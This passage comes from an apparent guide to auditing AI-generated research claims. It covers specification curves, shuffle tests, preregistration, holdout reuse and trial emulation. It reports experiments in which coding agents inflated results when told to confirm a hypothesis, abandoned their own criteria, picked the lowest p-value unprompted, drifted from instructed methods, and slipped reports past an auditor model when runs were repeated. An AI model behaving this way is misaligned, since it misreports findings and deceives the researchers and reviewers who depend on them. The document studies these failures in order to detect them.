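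The auditor caught many of the searches, but not enough to be a safeguard by itself. Under the strongest persona, 43% of runs passed. Someone who ran that persona three times would have about an 81% chance of getting at least one report past the auditor (1 − 0.57³), if the runs were independent. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which agents with different personas tried different specifications and many of their reports passed a review of their methods. The auditor in Bertran's experiment was Sonnet, which was also one of the analysts, and under ordinary instructions it rejected Sonnet's reports least often. Sonnet may have been the most careful analyst, or the auditor may have shared its habits.

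### What kind of instruction shifts the result

The skeptical and hopeful personas differed only modestly. The large shift came when Bertran and colleagues asked for a search. In other experiments, too, an agent's opinion of the hypothesis mostly mattered less than its instructions.

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, ran 640 sessions on four papers that had found no effect. According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), which summarizes this line of work, the agents refused direct requests for significant results and called them scientific misconduct. But when an instruction presented searching through specifications as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents searched systematically, and the results were most inflated where the study design left the most freedom.

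The agents were right to accept that a search through specifications can be honest. Running every defensible specification measures uncertainty if the analyst reports all the results, but it is p-hacking if the analyst reports only the most favorable one. The computation is the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to compare the log with the paper to tell which it was.

Alizadeh and colleagues found that an instruction can change the conclusion without changing the estimates much. They gave the immigration question to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each 20 times per condition. Telling the agents to hold a strong belief that immigration reduces support for social policies left the average estimates almost unchanged (−0.008 and −0.007 standard deviations for both). Asking them to pick the results that best fitted the hypothesis from among defensible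 analyses had a much larger effect on one of the agents.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to confirm | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates significantly in favor of the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that declared it supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's conclusions changed because it stopped committing to a standard. Under neutral instructions, half of its conclusions included a rule from its plan, such as requiring at least four of six survey items to show a significant negative effect. Under the confirming instruction, only 2 of 20 did. Twelve of those 20 plans had no criterion, and at least ten of those twelve runs ended in support. One run counted 16 of 18 effects pointing the right way as support, although all 18 came from the same respondents and so were not independent evidence.

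Codex looks steadier, and its verdicts hardly changed. Its share of significant estimates in the opposite direction fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, which Alizadeh and colleagues think suggests that the instruction was not influencing its choices. That seems backward, since an agent trying to confirm the hypothesis should produce fewer results against it. With 20 runs per condition, the drop could also be due to chance.

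Allen and Peterson used simulated data, so they knew the right answer. Their dataset followed prices in six departments of 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged with others. The mergers raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in the rest, so the average increase was about 4.2% once the mergers had taken full effect. A sound regression that ignored the delay and the differences between departments would find 1.8%. They asked 14 models either to determine the effect, to show that prices had risen, or to show that they had not. They collected 2,160 responses, including those to a second version that relabeled the hospitals as shops.

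The models that were most accurate under neutral wording tended to shift most when the user wanted to show no effect. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply. Allen and Peterson think that being able to see many ways to analyze the data, and to infer what a user wants, may make models both more accurate and more compliant.

Part of this trade-off may come from how they measured stability, which was by how far the estimate fell as a proportion of the neutral estimate. A model that found nothing under any wording would therefore count as perfectly stable, and a model that is weak at analysis has less of a correct answer to lose. The comparison also rests on 14 models, all since succeeded by newer ones. The trade-off is still a good reason not to treat a model's high score on an analysis benchmark as evidence that a user's wishes didn't influence its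 answer.

These experiments suggest checking whether the analyst's instructions ask for a particular result. A sentence that calls the hypothesis plausible is a minor concern, but a request to show, confirm or find the best support for something is serious, and a reviewer who finds one should set the verdict aside and look at the estimates.

### How to run the check

The procedure needs the dataset, the authors' definition of the effect and a modest computing budget.

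1. Fix the estimand, using the protocol of the target trial.
2. List the defensible specifications before running any of them.
3. Run all of them with an ordinary program.
4. Ask several AI models, with neutral prompts, to answer the question from scratch.
5. Plot the estimates, and report the share that support the claim and the full range.
6. Repeat the whole process on data with the outcome shuffled.

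Suppose the claim is that people aged 65 to 80 with high blood pressure who start an ARB develop less dementia over five years than people who start a calcium channel blocker. The authors report a relative risk of 0.80. A reviewer might list these choices:

| Choice | Defensible options |
|---|---|
| Time without either drug before entry | One year, or two |
| What counts as dementia | One diagnosis code, two codes on different dates, or a code plus a dementia drug |
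| What to adjust for | Age, sex and illnesses; the same plus other medicines; or the same plus earlier doctor visits |
| How to adjust | Matching, or weighting |
| Missing data | Leave those people out, or estimate the missing values |

These make 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 specifications. Some options don't belong on the list. Adjusting for blood pressure after treatment starts, for example, is a mistake because it would remove part of the drug's effect. How to treat people who die before developing dementia is a real choice, but it changes the quantity being estimated, so the reviewer settles it in the first step. Bad specifications can make a sound result look fragile, and if the list contains only trivial variations, the reviewer may not notice that a result is fragile.

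A specification curve shows all 72 results in one figure. The analyst sorts the estimates from lowest to highest, draws each with its confidence interval, and marks underneath which options produced it. Invented results for the ARB claim might look like this when sorted by the definition of dementia:

| Definition of dementia | Specifications | Median relative risk | Range | Significant reductions |
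|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code | 24 | 0.84 | 0.76 to 0.93 | 16 |
| Two codes | 24 | 0.95 | 0.88 to 1.03 | 2 |
| A code plus a dementia drug | 24 | 0.98 | 0.90 to 1.07 | 0 |

Of the 72 specifications, 18 (25%) support the claim, and the estimates range from 0.76 to 1.07. More importantly, the benefit depends on counting a single code as dementia, and that code may record only a doctor's suspicion. Averaging the 72 estimates would hide this. A better next step is to read the notes of a few hundred patients to find out which definition identifies people who really have dementia.

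The fourth step uses AI analysts to make choices that nobody thought to list. Each needs its own workspace. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. In trial runs where the agents could access each other's files, they copied one another's outputs, so their agreement would have been no evidence for the result. The reviewer should use models from more than one company, run each several times, and then try prompts worded to favor opposite answers, as Allen and Peterson recommend. If the estimate changes with the wording, something other than the data is influencing it.

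A reviewer can also give the agents the published specification and let them fill in only what the paper left out. Bertran and colleagues did this with the methods of one human team from the red-card study. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's estimate, so the choices the team left undocumented made little difference. If the estimates had varied widely, that would have shown that the methods section was missing something important, and comparing the runs could have identified it.

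### Running the pipeline on shuffled data

There is no obvious standard for how many of the curve's 72 estimates should be significant. If the drug had no effect, about 5% would be significant on average, or three to four. But the specifications use the same people, so their results tend to be similar, and twenty could be significant by chance.

To see how many significant reductions chance alone would produce, the analyst randomly reassigns the dementia outcomes among the patients, so that any link between drug and outcome is accidental, then runs all 72 specifications again. Suppose the real data gave 18 significant reductions, and 60 of 500 shuffled datasets give at least that many. Chance alone would then produce a result as favorable as the real one 12% of the time.

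The same trick can test an AI analyst, which may make different choices when given different data. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026), a project from Berkeley and Microsoft Research, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex yes-or-no questions about 11 published datasets. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For each dataset, the team ran it 100 times on the real data and 100 times on a version with every column shuffled separately. They also made changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding irrelevant columns, hiding the column names or opening the prompt with a strong opinion in either direction.

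They then applied two checks. The average answer on the real data had to be reliably above 50, and the overlap between the answers on real and shuffled data had to be below 0.2, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions).

Five datasets passed both checks, and five failed both. The remaining dataset, on class sizes in California schools, passed only the first, which shows why the second is necessary. Its average answer was 55.8, higher than the 53.5 for a dataset on mortgage lending that passed both. But its overlap was 0.28, against 0.10 for the mortgages, so the agent's weak yes about schools was too similar to its answers on noise. For all 11 datasets, including the six that failed at least one check, at least one run on the real data gave a yes, so an author who re-ran the agent until it gave a yes could have published that result for any of them.

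Rewolinski and colleagues looked at why the agent sometimes found strong relationships in shuffled data. In some runs it misinterpreted statistical significance. In others it ran several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value, although nobody had asked it to find an effect.

Asking the agent how sure it is doesn't replace re-running the analysis. A supervising agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeats would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the actual counts, at 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data.

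Most datasets reached a stable classification within five runs, but the three hardest needed far more. A reviewer could start with five runs per model and add more if the answers are split. Even the full 200 runs would cost only a few hundred dollars at the prices Zhu and Wang reported for their system.

A simpler version suits a reviewer who only wants to know whether the pipeline produces too many false positives. The reviewer runs it on 20 separately shuffled copies of the data, which should give about one significant result at a threshold of 0.05. Four or more would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so they would point to a fault in the pipeline.

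The shuffle has to preserve the data's structure. If a study includes both eyes of each patient, the analyst should move the two outcomes together. Shuffling the eyes separately destroys the similarity between a patient's two outcomes, so a program that wrongly treats them as unrelated would pass the check but still go wrong on the real data.

Passing also doesn't show that the effect is large enough to matter. When Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the pure noise with a signal that explained only 1% of the variation in the outcome, the agent tended to answer yes for the mortgage and red-card data, and the two datasets no longer passed.

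### When the analysts agree and are wrong

Shuffling removes every association in the data, including those caused by confounding. So if a pipeline detects nothing in the shuffled records and a strong effect in the real ones, the association is in the data, but it may be due to frailty or poverty rather than the drug.

A specification curve has the same limitation. A curve built from the adjustments tried in the Nurses' Health Study would have shown relative risks well below 1 throughout, because every specification compared current hormone users with never-users and so missed the early harm.

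AI analysts call for further caution because they resemble each other. Alizadeh and colleagues found that one run of a coding agent explored more options than one human team did, but repeated runs varied less than a group of human teams. Half of Claude Code's runs limited the analysis to the same 13 countries, compared with a quarter of the human teams. Claude Code also put the number of immigrants already present and the number arriving into its main model together, which none of the sampled human teams did. The researchers then measured the share of analytic decisions that each pair of fitted models had in common. The median was 0.55 between Claude Code and Codex, even though different companies built them, but 0.38 between Claude Code and the human teams and 0.45 between Codex and the human teams.

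This resemblance reduces what repetition is worth. If the errors of n analysts have an average correlation of r with each other, the group carries about as much information as this many independent analysts:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the results of 100 runs have a correlation of 0.5, they give about as much information as 2 independent runs. Running the agent another thousand times would leave that number at about 2. Replacing some of the runs with analyses by a different model, or by a human epidemiologist who disagrees about the method, lowers the correlation and so adds more information.

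AI analysts can also agree because they have all memorized the same published result. The red-card study is famous, and AI analysts in Bertran's pilot runs reproduced its conclusion from memory. When Rewolinski and colleagues had three data scientists score the 29 human reports on the agent's scale, 76% counted as a yes, compared with 86% of the agent's analyses. The agent may have found the same signal in the data as the human teams, or it may have reproduced their findings from memory. Hiding the column names helps separate the two explanations, but a model could still recognize a well-known dataset from its numbers.

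Disagreement between analyses needs as much care as agreement, because the most common answer isn't necessarily the best one. The redesigned hormone analysis, with its hazard ratio of 0.96, would have looked like an outlier on a specification curve of comparisons between current users and never-users. A reviewer who went with the majority would have rejected it, even though comparing each specification with the target trial would have shown that it was the only one worth keeping.

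## Fixing the plan in advance and testing on unseen data

Re-running an analysis shows how much a result depends on the analyst's choices, but it uses the same records that suggested the claim. If an AI analyst found a pattern in those records by luck, later analyses of the same records will tend to find it too. A reviewer can avoid this problem by asking the authors to commit to an analysis before anyone can see its result, then run it on data that was not used to produce the claim.

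Fixing the analysis in advance is called preregistration. The researcher deposits a hypothesis and an analysis plan in a public registry, which dates them. This shows readers that the test would have been the same if the data had come out differently, and a p-value means what it is supposed to mean only if that is true. Preregistration doesn't make the hypothesis more plausible or the plan better.

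### The evidence for preregistration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of which was registered beforehand, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onward, all registered beforehand, only 2 (8%) did. The later group includes both of the WHI's hormone trials.

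Registration could have this effect by stopping investigators from choosing the main outcome after seeing the results. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved a cardiovascular measure other than the declared outcome. If those investigators had been free to switch outcomes afterward, nearly half of the later trials could have reported success, which is not far from the earlier rate.

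Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop, and they have good reason to be cautious. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. They found no sign that later trials faced tougher comparisons, since about 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo. Going by their list of outcomes, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured something like blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Such measures are usually easier to change than heart attacks or deaths. This explains only part of the drop, because among trials that counted illness or death, the number with a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Also, 12 of the later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so registration probably came too late to affect their design.

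A Registered Report is a stricter form of registration in which peer reviewers judge the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and the journal commits to publishing the paper however the results turn out. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. *An Excess of Positive Results* examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers, and found positive results in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 Registered Reports to two ordinary papers from the same journal and period. On average, 46% of the hypotheses in the Registered Reports had at least partial support, compared with 78% in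 the ordinary papers.

Registration without the journal's commitment seems to do much less. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies to 193 similar ones without preregistration. The share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, but this is not the main improvement registration is supposed to bring.

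These comparisons are all observational, so they have the same weakness as the health claims in question. Researchers with doubtful hypotheses gain the most from a journal's promise to publish null results, so Registered Reports might contain more null results even if the format changed nobody's behavior. Van den Akker and colleagues add that people who preregister may be more conscientious than others. The evidence suggests that the promise to publish matters at least as much as the plan. This matters for AI-written papers because an AI analyst could register a hundred plans in an afternoon and its owner could submit only the one that worked. Reviewers should also ask for the authors' other registrations.

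### When the data already exist

Investigators in a trial can register their analysis plan before the first patient joins, but health records already exist, and the analyst may have looked at them before registering. *Registered reports in forensic science* explains that Registered Reports can cover existing data if researchers submit the plan before looking at the data. The journal usually has to trust that they haven't looked. An AI analyst may also have learned about the data indirectly, because its training text can include hundreds of papers based on the same survey.

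The options below run from weakest to strongest.

| Option | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Registering after looking at the data | Further changes to the analysis from that day on | Almost nothing |
| A logged environment that records every query | Hidden analyses, because an overseer can count them | Slower work, on the data holder's system and terms |
| Locked holdout data | Patterns that arose by luck in the records the analyst saw | Precision, because the holdout is only part of the data |
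| Another population's database | Luck, and the quirks of one database's patients and coding | Access, and work to match the definitions |
| Data not yet collected | Luck, and anything the analyst or model already knew about those records | Months or years of waiting |

Besides counting queries, a logged environment can keep researchers from browsing the patient records. *OpenSAFELY* describes a platform for English health records that keeps an audit trail of all code run on the real data and requires researchers to publish their code. As *A comprehensive high cost drugs dataset from the NHS in England* explains, researchers write their programs in the open using dummy data, and the platform runs the finished programs on the real records. An agent working this way couldn't scan the correlations before proposing a question. It could still submit hundreds of programs, but the reviewer would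 know how many. The drawback is restricted access. *Rates of serious clinical outcomes in survivors of hospitalisation with COVID-19* describes a system that only a small group with contracts can use and that releases only aggregate results.

A test on a locked holdout can easily miss a small effect. Suppose the full dataset would put the estimate of a real effect three standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence. If the data holder locks away a third of the records and tests the claim on those alone, the expected distance falls to 3/√3, or 1.73 standard errors, and the test would be significant only 41% of the time.

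Locking also works only for data that the analyst can't get elsewhere. Sargsyan points out that hiding a file does nothing if the model can rebuild a public dataset from another source. Anyone can download NHANES, so readers have to trust a team that promises to keep half of it locked. A hospital or insurer that has never released its records can enforce the lock.

Another country's database has different billing rules and prescribing habits, so an association that comes from one insurer's coding will probably not recur there. Confounding often does recur, because health-conscious people tend to behave alike in many countries. Data collected later may not remove it either. In the nurses' study, hormones looked almost as protective in 2000 as in 1991, even with a decade of new heart attacks in the data. Unseen data protect against luck and selective reporting but not confounding, so the design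 still has to pass the earlier checks.

### How an agent wears out a holdout

A holdout gives an unbiased result the first time someone uses it, but reusing it can make noise look predictive. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They simulated 20,000 people, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no method could truly predict the label more than 50% of the time. An analyst searched half of the people for measurements that correlated with the label and checked each one against the other half, the holdout. The analyst then built a prediction from up to 500 measurements that correlated with it in the same direction in both halves. This prediction appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on the holdout.

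The extra 13 points come from combining many small chance patterns. About 3,170 of the 10,000 measurements lean noticeably one way in the first half by luck, and about 500 of those also lean noticeably the same way in the holdout. Each of the 500, used alone, would label about 50.6% of the holdout correctly, and combining them raises that to about 63%. The patterns are specific to these people, so on new people the prediction would be right half the time.

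An agent can do the same without intending to cheat. If it tries a model, checks the holdout, adjusts the model and checks again, it learns a little about the people in the holdout each time. Running error budgets don't fix this, because they assume that the test data have not influenced the choice of hypothesis.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which puts a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the locked data.

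1. The analyst works freely on the training data, then submits a quantity to check, such as the share of people whom a risk score classifies correctly.
2. The program calculates that quantity on both the training data and the holdout. It compares the gap between them with a threshold, such as four percentage points, plus a little random noise.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, the program returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
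4. If the gap is above the threshold, the program returns the holdout figure with noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget of failures.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

Three invented risk scores show how this works with a budget of ten.

| Score | Training data | Holdout | What the analyst receives | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 71% | 70% | 71% | 10 |
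| Second | 78% | 70% | 70.6% | 9 |
| Third | 74% | 71% | 74% | 9 |

The third answer is three points too high because the method reveals so little. In the experiment with noise, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the measurements a real link to the label, the analyst could still build a good classifier.

The mathematical guarantee is less useful than the experiment. The proof allows an enormous number of questions as long as few of them fail, but its formula requires a holdout of about 70 million people for 1,000 questions, ten failures and answers within five percentage points. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment and didn't intend the proof's values to be used directly.

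*The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a version that returns less information, answering only yes or no, and so can test more kinds of hypothesis. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains that even those answers use up the data. In its experiment, a language model spent 200 rounds proposing changes to a program that classifies forest cover, and an evaluator judged every change on the same 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Up to 20.7% of the changes approved by the comparison methods were not real improvements. The paper's own method, REUSE, returns only the decision and requires stronger evidence over time. None of its approvals were false, and the final program was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

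The standard rises because REUSE has to allow for every path the agent could have taken. Suppose the agent tests one change per round and has had three approved in 49 rounds. Those approvals could have fallen in 18,424 different patterns, each of which could have led to a different fiftieth proposal. If the overall error rate is 5% and all of it goes to these tests, the first change needs a p-value below 1 in 80, and the fiftieth needs one below about 1 in 19 billion. Few health effects are strong enough to meet that last threshold in a dataset of ordinary size, so in practice the holdout is used up. A reviewer should therefore ask how many times any program accessed the holdout and what result it got each time.

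REUSE also assumes that the test data did not influence the agent before the first round. A model that has read papers about the dataset breaks that assumption.

### Two proposals from 2026

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to read food diaries or doctors' notes. A researcher who dislikes the result can reword the prompt until the result changes. Ordinary preregistration does little to prevent this, because the researcher could have tried every prompt before registering. The paper proposes that researchers choose their prompts using current models, register them with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run the analysis on the first qualifying model released after registration.

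Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, when none should have been. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in 100 food diaries had fewer calories, which should be the later day about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the later day at least 53% of the time. These hacks failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The researchers then followed their own protocol, registering their plan on March 25, 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and 6 of 7 hacks failed on it.

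The review task gives the better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 11% to 13% of the reviews as AI-written when it read them in batches, while the next model with usable answers labeled none. With 100 diaries, a coin toss reaches 53% about 31% of the time, so a lucky 53% on one model would fail to recur on the next about 69% of the time, close to the observed rate of 73%. Filtering out luck is useful, but the diary task provides little evidence about prompts that really do bias a model.

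The average wait for a qualifying model was only 14.5 days, and in simulations with real effects, switching models caused no detectable loss of power. However, the protocol protects only the measurement. It doesn't remove confounding in the records, because every new model reads the same records.

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes a setup that lets an agent search freely but records every attempt. It has four files: the researcher's instructions, the only program the agent may edit, a scoring file that is off limits to the agent, and a log of all attempts, including crashes. After the search ends, the researcher scores the chosen program once on data that were never in the agent's workspace.

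Shin asked agents to find a better way to combine 23 forecasters' predictions of economic growth in the euro area. In three runs, the agents made 661 attempts on data up to 2016, and Shin then tested each run's final method on data from 2017 to 2025. The table shows each method's error divided by the error of a simple average of the forecasts, so a number below 1 is an improvement.

| Run | Attempts | Search data | Holdout |
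|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

In the holdout, two of the three improvements shrank and the third disappeared. The remaining two could be due to chance, since the holdout had only 36 quarters and the p-values were 0.177 and 0.127. Shin calls the test "a guardrail rather than proof" and warns that the model may have learned about the holdout years during training.

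The log also showed how the agents drifted from the method they were given, which the final scores alone would not have revealed. Their instructions told them not to combine that method with others, but also encouraged radical ideas if progress stalled, and Run 2 ended up with a quite different method based on ranking the forecasters.

Shin's loop would need changes before anyone used it for health claims. Growth figures eventually come out, so a program can score a forecast against them, but health records never reveal a drug's true effect. If the score were the size or significance of the estimate, the loop would automate p-hacking. A safer score would measure how well the treated and untreated groups match, or how close the estimates for negative controls are to no effect, with the drug's estimate hidden until the search is over.

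### Exploration and vague plans

Some researchers object that registration stifles discovery. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers. They rated the Registered Reports as more rigorous and about equally novel and creative. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody could rate the projects that researchers dropped rather than plan in detail.

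Registration allows exploration. Even Registered Reports can include exploratory analyses added after the results are known. An AI analyst can search a dataset freely, provided that the paper calls the result exploratory and reports how many analyses came before it. Readers can then treat the result as a lead to test on other data. Ignoring unregistered work altogether would be a mistake. Hernán and colleagues designed their reanalysis of the nurses' data after the trial results were known, and it still taught researchers more about the original error than another comparison of current users with never-users would have, even a registered one.

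The other objection is that plans are often vague and researchers don't follow them. O’Mahony cites a study in which agreement between people counting the hypotheses in preregistrations was as low as 14%, and others that found frequent departures from the protocol. AI agents have the same fault, as the eye study showed. But AI also makes the problem easier to solve, because an agent can turn the plan into a working program and test it on dummy data before anyone opens the real records. The team can then register the program's fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone edits it. Checking that the team ran the registered program takes seconds.

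### A one-page plan

An overseer could ask for a plan like this one before releasing any locked data. It uses the invented claim that ARBs lower the risk of dementia. It assumes an AI analyst found the association in one insurer's records and the team now wants to test it in another's.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In people aged 65 to 80 with high blood pressure, starting an ARB instead of a calcium channel blocker lowers the five-year risk of dementia. This is a causal claim. |
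| Origin | An AI analyst found it in the first insurer's records after 72 specifications. The full log is attached. |
| Prior knowledge | Nobody on the team has seen the second insurer's records. The plan gives the model's name, version and training cutoff, and lists earlier papers that used these records. |
| Design | The target trial protocol is attached, with the matching data definitions. |
| Main analysis | One program, with its fingerprint. Dementia means two codes on different dates. The program adjusts for age, sex, illnesses, other medicines and earlier doctor visits. |
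| AI-read notes | None. If a model reads notes, the plan gives the prompts and the rule for choosing the model. |
| Negative controls | Fifty outcomes that neither drug affects, which a clinician approves before the run. |
| Access | The insurer runs the main program once and keeps the log. A crash counts as a run, and the team reports it. |
| Minimum size | 1,040 dementia cases. |
| Supported if | The 95% interval, after calibration on the negative controls, lies wholly below 1. |
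| Not supported if | The calibrated interval includes 1 and excludes 0.80, the original estimate. |
| Undecided if | The calibrated interval includes both 1 and 0.80. |
| Changes | The team dates and explains any change before the run. Any later analysis is exploratory. |
| Publication | The team posts the result within six months, whatever it is. |

The negative controls should run first because they reveal nothing about dementia and show whether the main test is worth running. With no systematic error, about 630 dementia cases would give an 80% chance of detecting a relative risk of 0.80. If the controls show systematic error with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the logarithmic scale, the same chance requires the 1,040 cases in the plan. If the standard deviation is 0.10, no number of cases is enough, and the team should look for a better database before using its one run on the current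 one.

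## Deciding whether a randomized trial is needed

Suppose the claim that ARBs lower the risk of dementia has passed every check so far. The analysis matches its target trial, the negative controls show no effect, most specifications give similar results, and a second insurer's records give a relative risk of 0.80 under a registered plan. Nobody has run the trial, so the reviewer has to decide whether doctors can act on the estimate or whether it only justifies a trial. The best guide is how closely observational emulations of other trials have matched the randomized results.

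### How often emulations match trials

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (BMJ, May 2026) compares 106 emulations from 49 studies with the trials they imitated. Ninety-nine of the emulations tested drugs, and more than half concerned heart disease or cancer.

| Measure | All 106 pairs | 62 closest emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two results | 0.58 (0.43 to 0.69) | 0.83 (0.73 to 0.89) |
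| Standardized difference small enough to be chance | 79% | 87% |
| Emulated estimate inside the trial's confidence interval | 69% | 79% |
| Same verdict on statistical significance | 50% | 58% |

The standardized difference is the gap between the two results divided by their combined standard error, and anything below 1.96 counts as agreement. Small studies pass this test easily because their wide confidence intervals are compatible with almost any result. Perfect emulations would still fail it about 5% of the time, or in about five of the 106 pairs, but 22 failed. Requiring both results to agree on statistical significance is too strict a test, as it was for the teams in the red-card study.

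The review also divided each emulation's ratio by its trial's ratio. The pooled result was 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03), where 1 means agreement on average, so the emulations had no clear overall bias. But errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, and in 18 pairs one ratio was more than about 1.4 times the other.

Some of the errors followed a pattern. Emulations made treatments look better than the trials did for blood clots (ratio of ratios 0.76, 0.58 to 1.00, nine pairs) and for major heart events and strokes (0.91, 0.85 to 0.98, 29 pairs). The same happened when the data came only from insurance claims (0.89, 0.81 to 0.98, 50 pairs). Emulations made treatments look worse for respiratory outcomes (1.20, 1.03 to 1.40), though that figure comes from only five pairs. A lower ratio means fewer clots or heart attacks among treated people, so values below 1 make the drug look more effective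 than it is, although the review describes them as underestimates of the treatment effect.

The 62 closest emulations measured the comparison drug and the outcome reasonably well. Their trials also lacked four features that routine records can't reproduce:

- treatment that started in hospital
- patients who had to stop their usual medicine when the trial began
- a preliminary phase that kept only patients who responded to one of the drugs
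- an effect that took a long time to appear

A reviewer can check for these before any trial exists, but passing the check is only mildly reassuring. When the review combined the most useful predictors in one model, they explained about 10% of the variation in how far emulation results were from trial results.

### One team, 32 trials

The studies in the BMJ review used many methods, whereas RCT-DUPLICATE, an FDA-funded project at Harvard Medical School, applied one method to 32 drug trials. Wang and Schneeweiss reported the results in 2023 in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. The team used three American insurance databases, matched new users of each drug on more than 100 characteristics, and registered every protocol before comparing outcomes. The correlation between the database and trial results was 0.82, and 75% of pairs agreed by standardized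 difference. These figures were 0.93 and 88% for the 16 closest emulations, and 0.53 and 69% for the other 16. The team sorted the trials into these groups after seeing the results, so the 0.93 probably overstates the agreement a little.

The failures had different causes. In SAVOR-TIMI, a trial of a diabetes drug against placebo, the hazard ratio was 1.00, but the emulation gave 0.81. Insurance records contain no placebo users, so the team compared the drug with a much cheaper one, whose users were probably poorer. In IMPACT, a trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease, the hazard ratio was 0.85, but the emulation gave 1.13. Some IMPACT patients had to give up a medicine they were already taking, which may have made the comparison group sicker than similar patients in ordinary care. The emulation may therefore have correctly estimated a different effect from the one the trial measured.

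Wang and Schneeweiss also tested control outcomes, where they knew what result to expect. Six emulations differed from their trials by more than chance would explain, and five of the six had passed their control test. A passed control therefore shouldn't be treated as a substitute for a trial. Negative controls are still worth using, since each emulation had only one and some of the errors came from design rather than confounding.

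Predicting a trial's result before it is known is a harder test than reproducing a known result, because nobody can adjust the analysis to match the answer. Slides from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) list seven such predictions, and six of those trials had results by April 2026.

| Trial | Emulation | Trial result |
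|---|---|---|
| SOUL (diabetes) | 0.85 (0.73 to 1.00) | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.96) |
| CAROLINA (diabetes) | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.05) | 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14) |
| PRONOUNCE (prostate cancer) | 1.35 (0.94 to 1.93) | 1.28 (0.59 to 2.79) |
| SEPRA (diabetes, interim result) | 1.30 (1.16 to 1.44) | 1.16 (0.89 to 1.51) |
| COBRRA-VTE (blood clots) | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 0.44 (0.31 to 0.63) |
| GRADE (diabetes) | 1.01 (0.87 to 1.17) | 0.79 (0.72 to 0.88) |

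The first four predictions agree with their trials by standardized difference, although PRONOUNCE stopped early and its confidence interval is too wide to be much of a test. The prediction for COBRRA-VTE had the right direction but underestimated the effect, and the one for GRADE missed a real effect. The team had rated its emulation of COBRRA-VTE as close and its emulation of GRADE as poor.

### Why these figures flatter a claim found by AI

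The 106 pairs are not a random sample of observational claims, because someone had thought each question worth a trial and each treatment was something a doctor could assign. RCT-DUPLICATE also kept only trials whose drugs, outcomes and main confounders appeared in the records, and whose emulation would have at least as much statistical power as the trial. If an AI analyst links blood cadmium to depression, its analysis has no new users, comparison drug or time zero, so the 79% doesn't apply to that claim. For a mined claim about a drug, 79% is better read as an upper limit.

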